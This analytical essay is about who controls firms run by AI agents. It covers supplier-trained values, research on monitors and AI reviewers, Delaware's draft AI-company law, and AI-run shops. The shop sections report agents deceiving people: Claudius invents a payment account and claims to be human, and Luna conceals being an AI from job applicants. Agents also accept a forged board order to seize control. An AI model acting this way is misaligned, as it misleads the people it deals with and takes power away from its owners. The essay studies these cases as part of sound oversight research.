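Suppliers set some of an AI's values before any customer uses it. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, uses the term stacked delegation for a firm handing part of its judgement to an AI whose supplier has already limited what the AI will recommend. The behavioural feasible set is the range of recommendations that remains. A manager who chooses from an AI's suggestions keeps formal authority, but the supplier has influenced which options she sees.

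Park wrote twenty business dilemmas, each with two defensible options. One option fitted the values that suppliers train for, such as safety and honesty, and the other served the firm's commercial interests. In one dilemma, contamination at a food plant is below the legal limit but rising, and the firm can either keep producing while monitoring the contamination or halt production to find the source. Park put each dilemma to each model 50 times in neutral wording. In another 150 runs, Park added a sentence or so about duties to shareholders, a financial crisis or pressure from competitors.

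Meta publishes two versions of its small Llama 3.1 model, one from before the training that instils these values and one from after. The untrained version favoured the value-consistent option in 10 of the 20 dilemmas, and the added pressure reversed its preference in 20 of 30 tests. The trained version favoured that option in 19 dilemmas, and pressure reversed its preference in 5 of 57 tests. OpenAI's gpt-5-mini and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured it in all 20. Pressure reversed GPT's preference in 15 of 60 tests and Claude's in 1, and none of these reversals involved physical safety or honesty.

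In a second study, the two versions of Llama ranked five groups with a stake in decisions such as cutting costs or moving a factory. Shareholders came first in 69% of rankings before the training and 28% after it, while customers went from 8% to 42%. The rankings favored some groups over others about as much after the training as before.

Park concludes that better prompting can't solve the problem, but the tests don't establish that. The models were small, and the pressure consisted of background facts such as a looming bankruptcy. Nobody told the model that the firm had decided to keep producing and wanted a plan for it. Ruth might also be glad to have an agent that halts a food plant regardless of her finances. These objections don't explain the difference between suppliers as easily. In dilemmas about harm to outsiders, pressure reversed GPT's choice in 7 of 9 tests and Claude's in 1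 of 9. Two owners with the same problem could unknowingly get different advice because they bought from different companies.

### An AI adviser for the owner

Ruth could use AI to close the gap in knowledge. She could have it read the agents' logs, she could test copies of the agents on invented cases, or she could have a second AI advise her. *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay on Dwarkesh Patel's website, imagines this at the scale of Google. The company's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can't oversee 200,000 employees, but copies of an AI version of him could review every change to the code and handle every negotiation. The essay says there would then be "no principal-agent problem" of employees pursuing something other than Google's bottom line. That may be true inside the firm, but copies that agree perfectly with one another can still disagree with the shareholders,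 who would face a single, extremely well-informed agent.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a good adviser raises E. If it finds the owner's best project 80% of the time and reports it faithfully, the owner of the low-congruence firm gets 84 instead of 21. But if the adviser's congruence is also 0.2 and the owner follows its advice, she gets about 20. The adviser therefore has to find out what the agents did and judge it as the owner would.

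Ruth probably can't do the first part well by herself. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes planted a defect. People readily noticed a problem when the automatic checks failed, but when the defect passed the checks, they fixed it in only 28 of 71 tasks. In 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Advanced programmers did better, fixing 57% of these defects compared with 17% for beginners. Seeing a failure helped only briefly. People caught 12 of 24 hidden defects straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between, though these groups were small.

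A clearer display of the agent's work may not be enough either. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. Experts are also unreliable at this kind of checking. The review *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites an experiment in which 203 peer reviewers found about a third of ten major errors in a paper.

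AI reviewers can do much better, depending on what they see. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted faults in the work of a simulated customer-support agent. Four kinds of fault left the agent's final reply unchanged. A model that saw only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these faulty cases, but it flagged correct cases just as often because they looked identical. When Mohammadi gave the same model the agent's steps and told it to check each one, it flagged every one of those faults and none of 100 correct cases. An adviser that reads only Ruth's monthly report is in the same position as the model that saw only the request and the reply.

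Logs are less useful if they mainly contain the agent's own account. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) tested six AI reviewers on 416 faulty runs by medical agents. Seeing the agent's reasoning did not make the reviewers better overall, and it made them worse at spotting wrongly reported clinical values. Together, the reviewers and a rule-based program that could consult the full patient record caught 97% of the planted errors. Ruth's equivalent of the patient record would be bank statements, the electricity meter and a count of the pallets.

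The reviewer also has to check the work. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), AI reviewers checked AI drafts and were told how common errors were. They caught every planted error when they made nine lookups, 48% when they made three, and none when they made no lookups. In 96% of reviews they made either nine lookups or none, switching from none to nine somewhere between stated error rates of 2% and 5%. That was reasonable, since the costs in their instructions made full checking worthwhile above 4.5%. But if Ruth tells her adviser that the agents are almost always right, it may not check their work at all.

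Advisers are worst at judging what an agent was entitled to decide, which is the question closest to ownership. Barres, Mekala and colleagues (2026), in *CoworkerBench*, gave AI agents jobs in simulated organisations. The agents usually did the technical work correctly, but they often made decisions, promises or disclosures that weren't theirs to make. One offered an advertiser a replacement slot before the sales manager had approved it. With a written list of what each job required, an AI judge matched the agreed verdict of two human reviewers on 98% of individual points. Without the list, four of five AI models objected to only 22% to 38% of failed workdays. In 39% of the lapses they let through, they described the forbidden act and called it right.

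The advertiser case also shows why trying out a copy once is not enough. The same agent, the best one tested, made the unapproved offer on two of three workdays. Across the benchmark, it solved 84% of tasks at least once in three attempts but only 50% in all three. Ruth would need to run her copies many times, which is easy with software but impossible with a human manager.

Buying the adviser from a different supplier helps less than one might expect. If one model is wrong 10% of the time and another 5%, both are wrong 0.5% of the time if their errors are independent, and 5% if the errors overlap completely. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested pairs drawn from 15 models on true and false claims, using the models' internal activity to infer which claims they accepted. When the two models came from different families, the correlation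 between their errors fell from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another way of reading the models it rose slightly. The models' accuracy mattered more than whether they came from different families. More accurate models may not differ much anyway, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more alike among accurate models, as well as among models from the same developer.

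Ruth can catch some of the errors her advisers share without knowing the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues present a claim and its opposite separately to two models. If both models accept both statements, they must share a mistake. Ruth could ask two advisers whether the plot next door is worth more than the asking price, and later ask them whether it is worth less. The method misses advisers that are consistently wrong.

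Ruth can also test an adviser by planting errors, as most of these researchers did. She might alter forty delivery records, book a lorry that nobody needs, and count how many of the changes the adviser reports. She doesn't need to know as much as the adviser, because she knows what she changed. The test works well for false records and unauthorised payments, but much less well for a gradual change in the firm's purpose, because she can plant only the kinds of error she has already thought of.

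## Delaware's draft law for companies managed by an AI agent

Ruth's rights as an owner have so far come from theory and from general company law. A draft bill in Delaware sets out what the owner of a company managed by an AI agent could do. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) reports that nearly 2.3 million businesses have registered in the state, including more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500. A form of company that Delaware adopts may therefore matter well beyond its borders.

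The Delaware General Assembly's draft *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code*, dated 2 June 2026, would create a type of company called the Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC. An AIC would have an AI agent as its manager and exactly one owner, called the member. At first, AICs would exist only in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which the state can exempt companies from some of its rules. Quinn reports that, as of 19 November 2026, nobody had introduced the bill in the state legislature.

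The draft defines an AI agent as software that acts autonomously to implement "specific, predetermined goals" without routine human supervision. This definition matches Ruth's division between means and ends. The member sets the goals in a public statement of purpose, and the agent manages the business.

### What the owner may decide

Suppose for now that Ruth is the member of an AIC that runs her warehouse. The table lists her main powers and the questions each lets her decide when her contracts leave them open.

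| The member may | Section | What Ruth can settle with it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designate the manager | 81-102, 81-301 | Who runs the warehouse | It must be an AI agent |
| Change the agent's structure, abilities and training | 81-205 | How the agent weighs growers against profit | No claim on a supplier who rents her the model |
| Set and amend the statement of purpose | 81-201, 81-202 | Whether the firm exists for income or for cheap storage | Any lawful purpose except banking |
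| Read any record | 81-705 | Whether she needs to use her other powers | The agent writes most of the records |
| Pay out profit | 81-406 | Whether the firm grows or pays her | The company must keep a minimum of capital |
| Sell the company | 81-502 | Who sets its goals next | She must sell all of it to one buyer |
| Dissolve the company | 81-601 | Whether the firm continues at all | She has to wind up its affairs |

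In Hart's theory, the owner decides whatever the contracts leave open, but in an AIC those decisions go first to the agent. The agent manages the business except where the statute provides otherwise, and the member has only the powers the statute confers. If a customer wants to store four tonnes of lithium batteries, and neither the statute nor the company's operating agreement covers the request, the agent accepts or refuses it. Ruth can't sign the storage contract herself, because being the member doesn't entitle her to act for the company.

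She can overrule the agent, though, because the operating agreement binds it and, as the only member, she could normally amend the agreement the same day to ban batteries. She probably couldn't require her own approval for every contract, because the agreement can't change the rule that the agent manages the company. Shareholders in an ordinary Delaware corporation can't simply reverse the directors' decisions either, but they can usually vote the directors out.

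As an exception to the agent's control, the draft lets only the member start a lawsuit to enforce the company's rights. If a haulier loses a load, the agent can complain in writing but needs Ruth to file the lawsuit. However, John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the corporate lawyer who was the draft's main author, told Spotlight Delaware, a local news site, that AI agents might file and defend lawsuits.

### Dismissing or retraining the agent

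The draft contains no express right to dismiss the agent. If the company lacks a manager, the member must run the business herself and designate a new AI agent within 30 days, but the draft does not specify how the vacancy may arise. A court would probably infer that whoever designates the manager may also withdraw the designation. To be safe, Ruth could put a dismissal clause in the operating agreement, though somebody might argue that it varies the rules on management. She could also use cruder methods, such as cutting off the agent's access to the bank account or retraining it until it is effectively a different agent.

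The 30-day limit may matter more than the missing clause. If an AIC goes 30 days without an AI agent, a creditor, the Secretary of State or the Attorney General may ask the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, to dissolve it. Ruth can dismiss one agent after another, but she can't run the warehouse herself permanently with a few employees unless she moves the business into another kind of company. Competition might make AI agents indispensable as a class, but in an AIC the law would make them so even without competitive pressure.

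Ruth can decide alone to dissolve the company, but she must then settle its contracts and pay its debts. If she notifies known creditors, they must have at least 120 days to make their claims, and other people may have up to three years after a public notice. The company may keep trading for a reasonable time so that its assets don't lose value. Ruth's right to close the company is therefore less useful than a working password for meeting the third of the five conditions, which is whether an order tonight would change what the firm does tomorrow.

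The right to change the agent's training could be very valuable if she owned the model. If she rents it, she can't enforce the right against the supplier, who isn't a party to the operating agreement. She could still change the agent's instructions, the tools it can use and its spending limits, and some suppliers sell a limited form of extra training. But she couldn't remove values the supplier had trained into the model, such as those Park found to differ between companies, or stop the supplier from changing them.

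The operating agreement must summarise the agent's structure, abilities and training, and a supplier could make that summary false by updating the agent without telling the owner. The draft places no duties on the company that develops or supplies the agent, so it does nothing about the hold-up problem that comes with renting AI.

### Reading the records

The agent must document every action in a signed record, and Ruth may read all of these records. Setting an hourly price for a single pallet space would alone produce 8,760 records a year, so she would need an AI adviser to read them. This is still a real improvement on a monthly report, because the adviser would have the agent's individual steps to check, which made the difference in Mohammadi's tests.

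But the agent still writes the records, and the draft doesn't require an independent accountant. An agent that booked an unnecessary lorry could also record a reason for it. The state may inspect the records, and the company must tell its trading partners how to complain to the state, but those complaints don't go to Ruth. To meet the second condition, she would still need a source of information that the AI doesn't control.

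### Profits, debts and duties

Either the agent or the member may decide to pay out profit. Ordinary shareholders depend on the directors for a dividend, so Ruth would have a stronger right than most owners. The expansion agent that reinvested everything for ten years could no longer do so against her wishes, as long as the company had some cash left.

That qualification matters because the company has to stay "adequately capitalized". Among other things, its assets must exceed its debts by more than a minimum that the Secretary of State sets, and it must hold at least that minimum in cash or securities that it can quickly sell. Suppose the minimum is $50,000 and the company has $200,000 in cash. The expansion agent pays a $170,000 deposit on the plot next door, leaving $30,000. The company is no poorer, since the deposit is an asset, but it can't pay Ruth anything. She has to put in $20,000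 to restore the minimum, and a creditor can enforce that obligation if she doesn't. An ordinary purchase by an AI agent can therefore oblige the owner to put in money, which gives her a good reason to limit its spending in advance.

Until she pays, Ruth also loses some protection from lawsuits. The draft protects her from claims that the company was merely her instrument or acted as her agent, but only if the company had enough capital at the time of the act in question.

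The draft leaves unclear how much Ruth would owe after a serious accident. Suppose the company has $500,000 in assets and owes $2 million because a forklift injured a driver. One provision frees the member from the company's debts, "by way of contribution or otherwise". Another requires her to contribute whatever keeps the company adequately capitalised, which here would be more than $1.55 million. If the first provision prevails, the driver gets only what the company has. If the second prevails, Ruth has less protection than the owner of an ordinary limited liability company (LLC), who generally risks only what they have put in.

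Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, told the *Financial Times* that the liability shield seemed too generous and poorly justified, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). His criticism fits the first reading but fits the second much less well, at least when the member has money of its own.

Despite the shield, the member is liable if it uses the company for fraud or a wilful violation of law, or if it lets the company do business that it knew, or should have known, was outside the statement of purpose. This last exception gives Ruth a reason to make the statement broad. If the purpose is "low-cost storage of farm produce and light manufactures", an agent that accepts lithium batteries arguably exceeds it, and Ruth, who may read every record, arguably should have known. "Storage and related services" would be much safer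 for her but would give the agent almost no guidance on what she wants. A careful lawyer would probably keep the public statement fairly broad and put the aim of cheap storage in the operating agreement, which also binds the agent.

The draft presumes that the AI agent and the company know whatever the agent can derive from its training, and that the agent intended the foreseeable results of its acts. A company therefore can't easily defend itself by arguing that nobody meant to break the law. But the draft doesn't attribute the agent's knowledge to a member like Ruth, so an injured person who wants money from her has to show what she herself did and knew, or should have known.

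Ruth also owes the company duties of loyalty and care, which is unusual for a sole owner. Delaware's Supreme Court held in 1988 that the directors of a wholly owned subsidiary should manage it in the interests of its parent. An AIC roughly reverses this arrangement, because the owner owes express duties to the company but the software that runs it has no express duty of loyalty to her. Ruth's duties would seldom matter while the business is healthy, because only she, as the member, may sue in the company's name, and she is unlikely to sue herself. They could matter if the company failed and a court appointed a receiver to collect what it was owed.

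### The sandbox

A committee with ten voting members would decide which AICs may operate. Its members are the Secretary of State, who chairs it, the Attorney General, the Chief Justice, the chair of the state's AI Commission, two lawyers and two people with AI experience appointed by the governor, and two people appointed by the Secretary of State. Applicants list the state rules from which they want an exemption, and any agency that administers one of those rules can refuse to exempt them from it. Criminal and consumer protection law still apply in full.

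The sandbox lasts 30 months, and each company may test in it for up to 24. The whole act expires 36 months after it becomes law. Since the state has up to six months to open the sandbox, the sandbox and the act could end on the same day. A company that registered ten months after the opening would have at most 20 months to test, although the draft gives AICs "perpetual duration" in principle.

Every applicant must swear that it has "the technical and operational ability to terminate" its agent when the trial ends or if the state suspends it earlier. The owner could presumably use the same switch, so Ruth may gain more from this requirement than from some of her statutory powers. She can sue the company to enforce her rights, and the operating agreement binds the agent whether or not the agent has signed it. But a court can't fine or jail software that ignores an order, so the fifth condition,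 enforcement, also depends on somebody being able to turn the agent off. The draft requires an oath and a plan that the committee judges adequate, but it doesn't require a test of the switch.

The state's power to stop an AIC is much more explicit than the owner's. The Secretary of State, or someone she names, may immediately suspend a company and order its dissolution, for example if she reasonably believes it is breaking the law, acting outside its approved application or harming the state's interests. A company can appeal to the committee that she chairs, but not to a court.

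These rules also narrow Ruth's choice of goals. An AIC may have any lawful purpose, for profit or not, but in the sandbox it may test its business only with other entities, which the draft defines to exclude individuals. Ruth's company couldn't rent a pallet space to a grower who trades in her own name, and a shop such as Andon Market, which an AI agent runs in San Francisco, couldn't use the sandbox to sell to passers-by. If Ruth changed the warehouse's purpose halfway through the trial, she might need to submit a new application. She would meet the fourth condition, room to choose, only within what the committee had approved.

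### The dispute over the draft

Two of the AIC's sponsors make the main public case for it in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026). John Nay runs the AI company Norm Ai, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State. They argue that AI agents will run businesses whatever the law provides, and that a ban would fail or drive the activity offshore, beyond the reach of any court. If an agent works through a registered company with its own money, they say, people who are harmed know whom to sue, and the state can observe the results before writing permanent rules.

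According to Spotlight Delaware, Patrick Callahan, chair of the committee that proposed the draft, said at its June meeting that the investment bank Morgan Stanley was already giving AI agents access to stock trading platforms. He argued that nobody is clearly accountable when such agents do harm.

But an ordinary LLC already gives an injured person something to sue. Ruth could put her agents in one today and be its only human manager. She would have limited liability without having to document every action or ask a committee for permission. For the public, the AIC mostly adds supervision: logs, minimum capital, disclosure and an off switch. Its appeal to owners, according to Zeberkiewicz, is the liability shield. If LLC owners already have most of that protection, companies may join mainly for the exemptions from state rules or not join at all, and Delaware would then learn little from the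 trial.

Delaware also has a financial motive. Taxes and fees on companies bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue, and Patibanda-Sanchez told a June meeting of the AI Commission that a new kind of company would be a "huge benefit". The trial itself wouldn't raise much, since a thousand AICs would pay only $1 million at the draft's annual tax of $1,000. The state would gain more if the AIC became a permanent form of company, which she has said she wants if the trial goes well.

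The two sponsors' roles have invited a charge of conflict of interest. Nay's company, Norm Ai, leads the public-private partnership that is developing the framework for industry's involvement with AICs. Patibanda-Sanchez would chair the committee that admits applicants, appoint two of its members, set the minimum capital and be able to suspend companies. They disclosed in the article that Norm Ai leads the partnership and that Patibanda-Sanchez would sit on the committee, but they didn't mention her other powers under the draft. Industry's influence extends beyond Norm Ai. In April the billionaire Mark Cuban wrote on X that some state should let anyone form a company with an AI agent and a digital currency, and Governor Matt Meyer replied, "On it!"

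The draft has no conflict-of-interest rule of its own for the committee, though Delaware's general ethics law may cover its members. Applicants' records would be exempt from public disclosure, so a reporter who suspected favouritism would have trouble checking, and nobody could challenge an admission in court.

James Comer, the Republican chairman of the US House Oversight Committee, wrote to Meyer on 26 October asking for documents about the plan, including its safety assessments and industry's role in it. TechSpot reports that he warned of possible federal legislation to restrict state AI initiatives. According to Le Fil IA's *Pas d'humain aux commandes* (2026), a summary of an Ars Technica article written by AI agents, Comer argued that the AIC would help human owners escape responsibility for the AI's reckless or harmful acts. He also feared that companies might use such state initiatives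 to capture their regulators and shut out competitors.

The governor's office said it was reviewing the letter. A state representative on the sandbox subcommittee had already said the legislature wouldn't consider the proposal before 2027. The bill would need three-fifths of each chamber, because Delaware's constitution requires that majority for new taxes and licence fees.

### Whether a person stands behind the member

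Ruth couldn't be the member of a sandbox AIC herself. The draft's general rules allow individual members, but only entities organised in Delaware may apply for the trial. She would have to form an LLC, say, to own the AIC. This could help her if the driver's lawyers won their claim for more capital, because the claim would be against the LLC, which might own nothing but the AIC. The committee would, however, want proof beforehand that the LLC had enough money. The AIC would also survive Ruth's death, because an LLC can carry on under her heirs, whereas an AIC dissolves if the death of an individual member leaves it without one.

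The draft requires living people for some smaller jobs but not at the top of this chain. The member designates a person to represent it, the application names a contact, and the registered agent, who receives legal papers, must keep somebody in the office. The representative needn't own any part of the member or have a say in its decisions, so a retired bookkeeper paid a small monthly fee would qualify.

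Delaware's corporation statute is stricter about who manages a company. It requires every director to be a natural person (a human being), although an AI may write everything the directors read. If the AIC's member is a corporation, at least one person therefore has a legal duty to oversee that corporation. But the draft also lets the member be an LLC, a limited partnership or a statutory trust, all of which other companies can manage. The draft makes software the manager of the AIC itself, so it drops the requirement for human directors where that requirement would matter most.

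The rule doesn't guarantee much. In Aghion and Tirole's model, poorly informed directors would approve nearly everything a well-informed AI proposed. But shareholders can vote out a human director, and a court can question her. If she betrays the company, the court can also make her pay, which wouldn't work on software because it has no money of its own to lose.

### Companies with no members

Earlier legal scholarship bears on the sponsors' claim that AI will run companies anyway. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014) that existing American law already lets software run a company that nobody owns. His method has four steps.

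1. A person forms an LLC and is its only member.
2. She gives it an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a certain program decides.
3. She transfers the program and some money to the company.
4. She withdraws, so the company has no members but its agreement remains in force.

The company, but not the program, is a legal person, so the company can own property, sign contracts and sue. The agreement commits the company to do as the program decides. No human has residual control rights, and nobody has the residual claim.

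One objection is that LLC statutes generally dissolve a company that has lost all its members. The model statute Bayern relied on, which a number of states have adopted, does so after 90 days. Bayern answered that this rule is only a default. The statute lists the rules that an operating agreement may not change, and this isn't one of them, so the founder can override it in the agreement.

Another objection is that a court might find that no operating agreement survives once the last member leaves, because the model statute defines it as an agreement of all the members. Matthew Scherer rejects the whole idea in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2019), denying that LLC law contains any such loophole. Judges would probably be reluctant to read a statute written for business owners as allowing a company with no owner.

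Bayern has a variant that doesn't need a memberless company. The founder forms two LLCs, makes each a member of the other, and then leaves both. Each company has a member, as the law requires, but no human is a member of either. This arrangement seems harder to defeat because it doesn't depend on an unusual reading of the rule on dissolution.

The AIC draft blocks the original method, because an AIC with no member dissolves and the operating agreement cannot override this rule. The draft also bars one AIC from being the member of another, so two AICs can't own each other directly. But it doesn't restrict who owns the LLC that owns an AIC. Suppose AIC One belongs to an LLC whose only member is AIC Two, and AIC Two belongs to another LLC whose only member is AIC One. Each AIC then has a permitted member, yet none of the four companies has a human owner.

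This ring would be hard to build in the sandbox, because the committee would have to approve both companies and would see the names of the people behind the applications. After approval, though, the founder could hand over the two LLCs without transferring either AIC. The draft restricts only transfers of the member's interest in the AIC, although the committee could adopt rules against such a sale. If Delaware later made the AIC permanent and dropped the committee, the text alone would not ensure the first condition, that a human holds the right. Requiring the company to name a living person who ultimately controls the member would largely fix this.

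Lynn LoPucki, another American law professor, accepted Bayern's method but warned about its consequences in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018). He expected companies without human controllers to do best in crime and terrorism, where having no one to send to prison gives them the greatest advantage over companies run by people. A program could also use a company's identity to trade and build up wealth without anyone realising that it was software.

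LoPucki doubted that governments could stop this. They often don't know who controls the companies they register, and a company can move to another jurisdiction when the rules tighten. States that compete for registration fees have little reason to tighten their rules. In 2021 Congress required many companies to report who owns or controls them, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States.

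His prediction about crime is more speculative, because a criminal program might manage with cryptocurrency and no company, and a registered company has assets that a court can seize. His point about competition between states fits Delaware better, given what its officials have said about revenue. But an AIC would hide a program poorly, since it must have "AIC" or the full phrase in its name and must tell its trading partners that it is part of a test. Anyone who wanted to hide a program behind a company would choose an ordinary LLC. The draft leaves Delaware's LLC statute as it is, so a founder whom the committee turned away could immediately try Bayern's method.

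## Shops run by AI agents in San Francisco and at Anthropic

Nobody has formed one of Delaware's AI companies yet, but since 2025 owners have put AI agents in charge of real shops under ordinary law. Most of these shops involve Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up of about ten people. Y Combinator's directory entry, *Andon Labs*, lists its speciality as "autonomous organizations without humans in the loop". The shops are tiny and have mostly lost money. In each, an owner gave an agent a goal in a few sentences and watched how it handled everything the goal left out.

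### Project Vend

For about a month in spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let a version of Claude run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. The agent's instructions, quoted in Anthropic's *Project Vend*, began "You are the owner of a vending machine" and included an order to generate profits. The agent chose the stock and the prices, but by Hart's definition it owned nothing, because Anthropic and Andon Labs could rewrite its instructions or close the shop. Andon Labs was also the shop's wholesaler, which the agent didn't know.

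The agent, nicknamed Claudius, was good at finding suppliers and refused orders for anything dangerous, but it ran the shop badly. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius said it would keep the request in mind. It sold tungsten cubes, which an employee had first requested as a joke, for less than it had paid. For a time it told customers to send money to an account it had made up. It gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount, although they made up about 99% of its customers. When an employee pointed this out, Claudius agreed that it was a problem and announced the end of discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. On the night of March 31 it began claiming to be human, and the next morning it promised to deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer.

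The shop lost money and gave away goods such as bags of crisps. Anthropic suspected that Claude's training as a helpful assistant had made it too willing to grant customers' requests. If so, the shop fits the finding from Park's tests that training by the supplier can override what a firm's owner wants.

In Anthropic's second report, also called *Project Vend* (2025), newer Claude models took over the shop. Claudius now had software for tracking customers, a web browser, and a stock list that showed what it had paid for each item. It still couldn't make payments, so it had to check with a person before buying anything. The business spread to New York and London, and it rarely had a losing week. Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to a simple procedure that made Claudius check costs and delivery times before quoting a price.

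The owners also gave Claudius a boss, an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, and Claudius gave away half as many items. But Cash approved about eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for every one it refused, and it refused more than a hundred. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, so much of the generosity the owners had wanted to stop continued in those forms. Some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. Anthropic thinks the shop may have made money despite Cash. Cash ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots, so it gave the owners very little extra control.

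### Taking orders from the wrong people

Some of the customers' tricks in the second phase bear on ownership. During a vote on a name for the AI chief executive, an employee persuaded Claudius that a whole department had voted for his choice, and Claudius ended up announcing that a colleague called Mihir was the actual chief executive. The people running the project had to take control back. Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*, who were testing their own machine, produced an official-looking document saying that the board had suspended Cash's powers and all for-profit sales. According to a passage from the newspaper's story quoted on Hacker News, Cash discussed it with Claudius and accepted the coup, and everything in the machine became free.

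Claudius's shop would easily have met the third condition, that the owner can change or stop the firm, but anyone with a plausible document could also have changed or stopped it. An owner's right gives little control if the agent gives the same weight to a stranger's orders. A human manager who received a strange letter from the board would probably call a director. Ruth's agents would need a similar way to check, such as routinely asking for a password that only she knows.

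The agents also nearly broke the law without realizing it. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and Cash drew up terms for 400 pounds. Another employee then mentioned the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 law that bans such contracts, and Cash cancelled the plan. Nobody had told the agents to obey this law, but any owner would have wanted them to.

### Andon Market

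Andon Labs next tried a full-sized shop. It signed a three-year lease on a building in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna was told to open a store and make a profit. Beyond that, Luna could do "whatever it wanted" with the space, according to the launch post quoted in blooloop's *Andon Market*.

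Luna, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, decided to sell books, candles, prints and games. It designed the brand, set the prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural, interviewed applicants by phone and hired staff. The shop opened in April 2026. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports early mistakes with employees' schedules and some large, unnecessary orders.

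Luna also made some decisions that its owners might have preferred to make themselves. It didn't tell some applicants that it was an AI when it judged that telling them would hurt its chances of hiring them, according to daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*. Moneywise reports that Luna changed the staff handbook after it saw an employee on a security camera using a phone during a quiet spell. An instruction to make a profit doesn't cover how candid to be with applicants or how closely to watch staff, so Luna decided both.

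Some decisions did go to people. Luna told Sherwood News that it asked a board at Andon Labs to approve changes to opening hours, large purchases and shifts in policy. In *On Running a Real Business*, a post on Andon Market's website, it described making dozens of decisions a day, most of them without human input, and consulting the board when a tool broke or the strategy was unclear. Both descriptions come from the agent, which is not a reliable source. It once explained to NBC why a certain brand of tea suited the shop, then emailed within minutes to admit that the shop sold no tea. An archived copy of Andon Market's home page calls the shop San Francisco's first "AI-owned boutique" and quotes "Luna, Owner", although Andon Labs held the lease.

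### Who dismissed the employee?

In August 2026 Andon Labs announced that Luna had dismissed an employee, which to the company's knowledge was the first time an AI boss had done so. The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it when the handbook dropped out of its working memory. It issued warnings and arranged extra training but went no further. Andon Labs eventually asked it to look up its own rules and consider whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

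Fortune (2026) reports that Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, describes its businesses as having no human "decision-makers". That description doesn't fit the dismissal very well, because the owner raised the question, pointed the agent to the relevant rule, and then approved an answer it had partly suggested itself. In a post quoted in The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), Andon Labs calls the dismissal "a single event and admittedly one where we had to remind her to act". The company also wrote that it hadn't been sure a current model would make such a decision. Luna may have had some real authority, in that it could have recommended keeping the employee, but it is hard to tell how the owner would have responded.

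Luna had no formal authority over the matter. Andon Labs employs the shop's staff directly, on guaranteed pay, so that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone. The company could therefore have refused the recommendation by doing nothing. Ruth gave her agents much more authority. They sign supply contracts in her name, and she can reverse one only by acting in time.

### The accounts

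The shop lost almost $40,000 in its first five months, according to *TIME*'s reporting as summarised in InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект вперше звільнив людину* (2026). At that rate the original $100,000 would last about a year of the three-year lease, though some of the early spending presumably went on setup. Luna had predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely.

By mid-September the shop was still open and still losing money. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), which links to a local reporter's account, describes a shop with no customers and nothing useful to buy. Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* reports that the staff were satisfied, although one of them had told *TIME* that the arrangement was sickening and that he was there because he needed a job. Meanwhile, Andon Labs announced that it was opening up its platform.

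Its café in Stockholm has done no better. Mona, an agent running on Google's Gemini, received about $21,000 and instructions to run a profitable café, be friendly and work out the details itself. It arranged electricity, permits for outdoor seating and accounts with wholesalers, and it also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that by May the café had sold $5,700 worth of food and drink and spent more than $16,000, much of it on setting up. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that in November it was making fewer than ten sales on most days. On many days the bill for running the model was at least as large as the revenue.

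The café also has the simplest way so far of meeting the second condition, knowing what the firm does. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, and 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. Willison (2026) recounts in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* that the baristas began putting such purchases on a shelf in view of the customers, which they called the Hall of Shame. Anyone from Andon Labs who walked in could see mistakes that Mona would probably not have thought to report, but a fully automated warehouse would have no staff to display them.

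### How newer models pursue profit

Claudius, Luna and Mona all began on models that are now well behind the best. The most direct evidence about newer models comes from a simulation, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, which gives a model $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco to run for a simulated year. The model finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and deals with complaints. Some suppliers try to cheat it, and some go out of business. Andon Labs tells the model that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance" at the end of the year.

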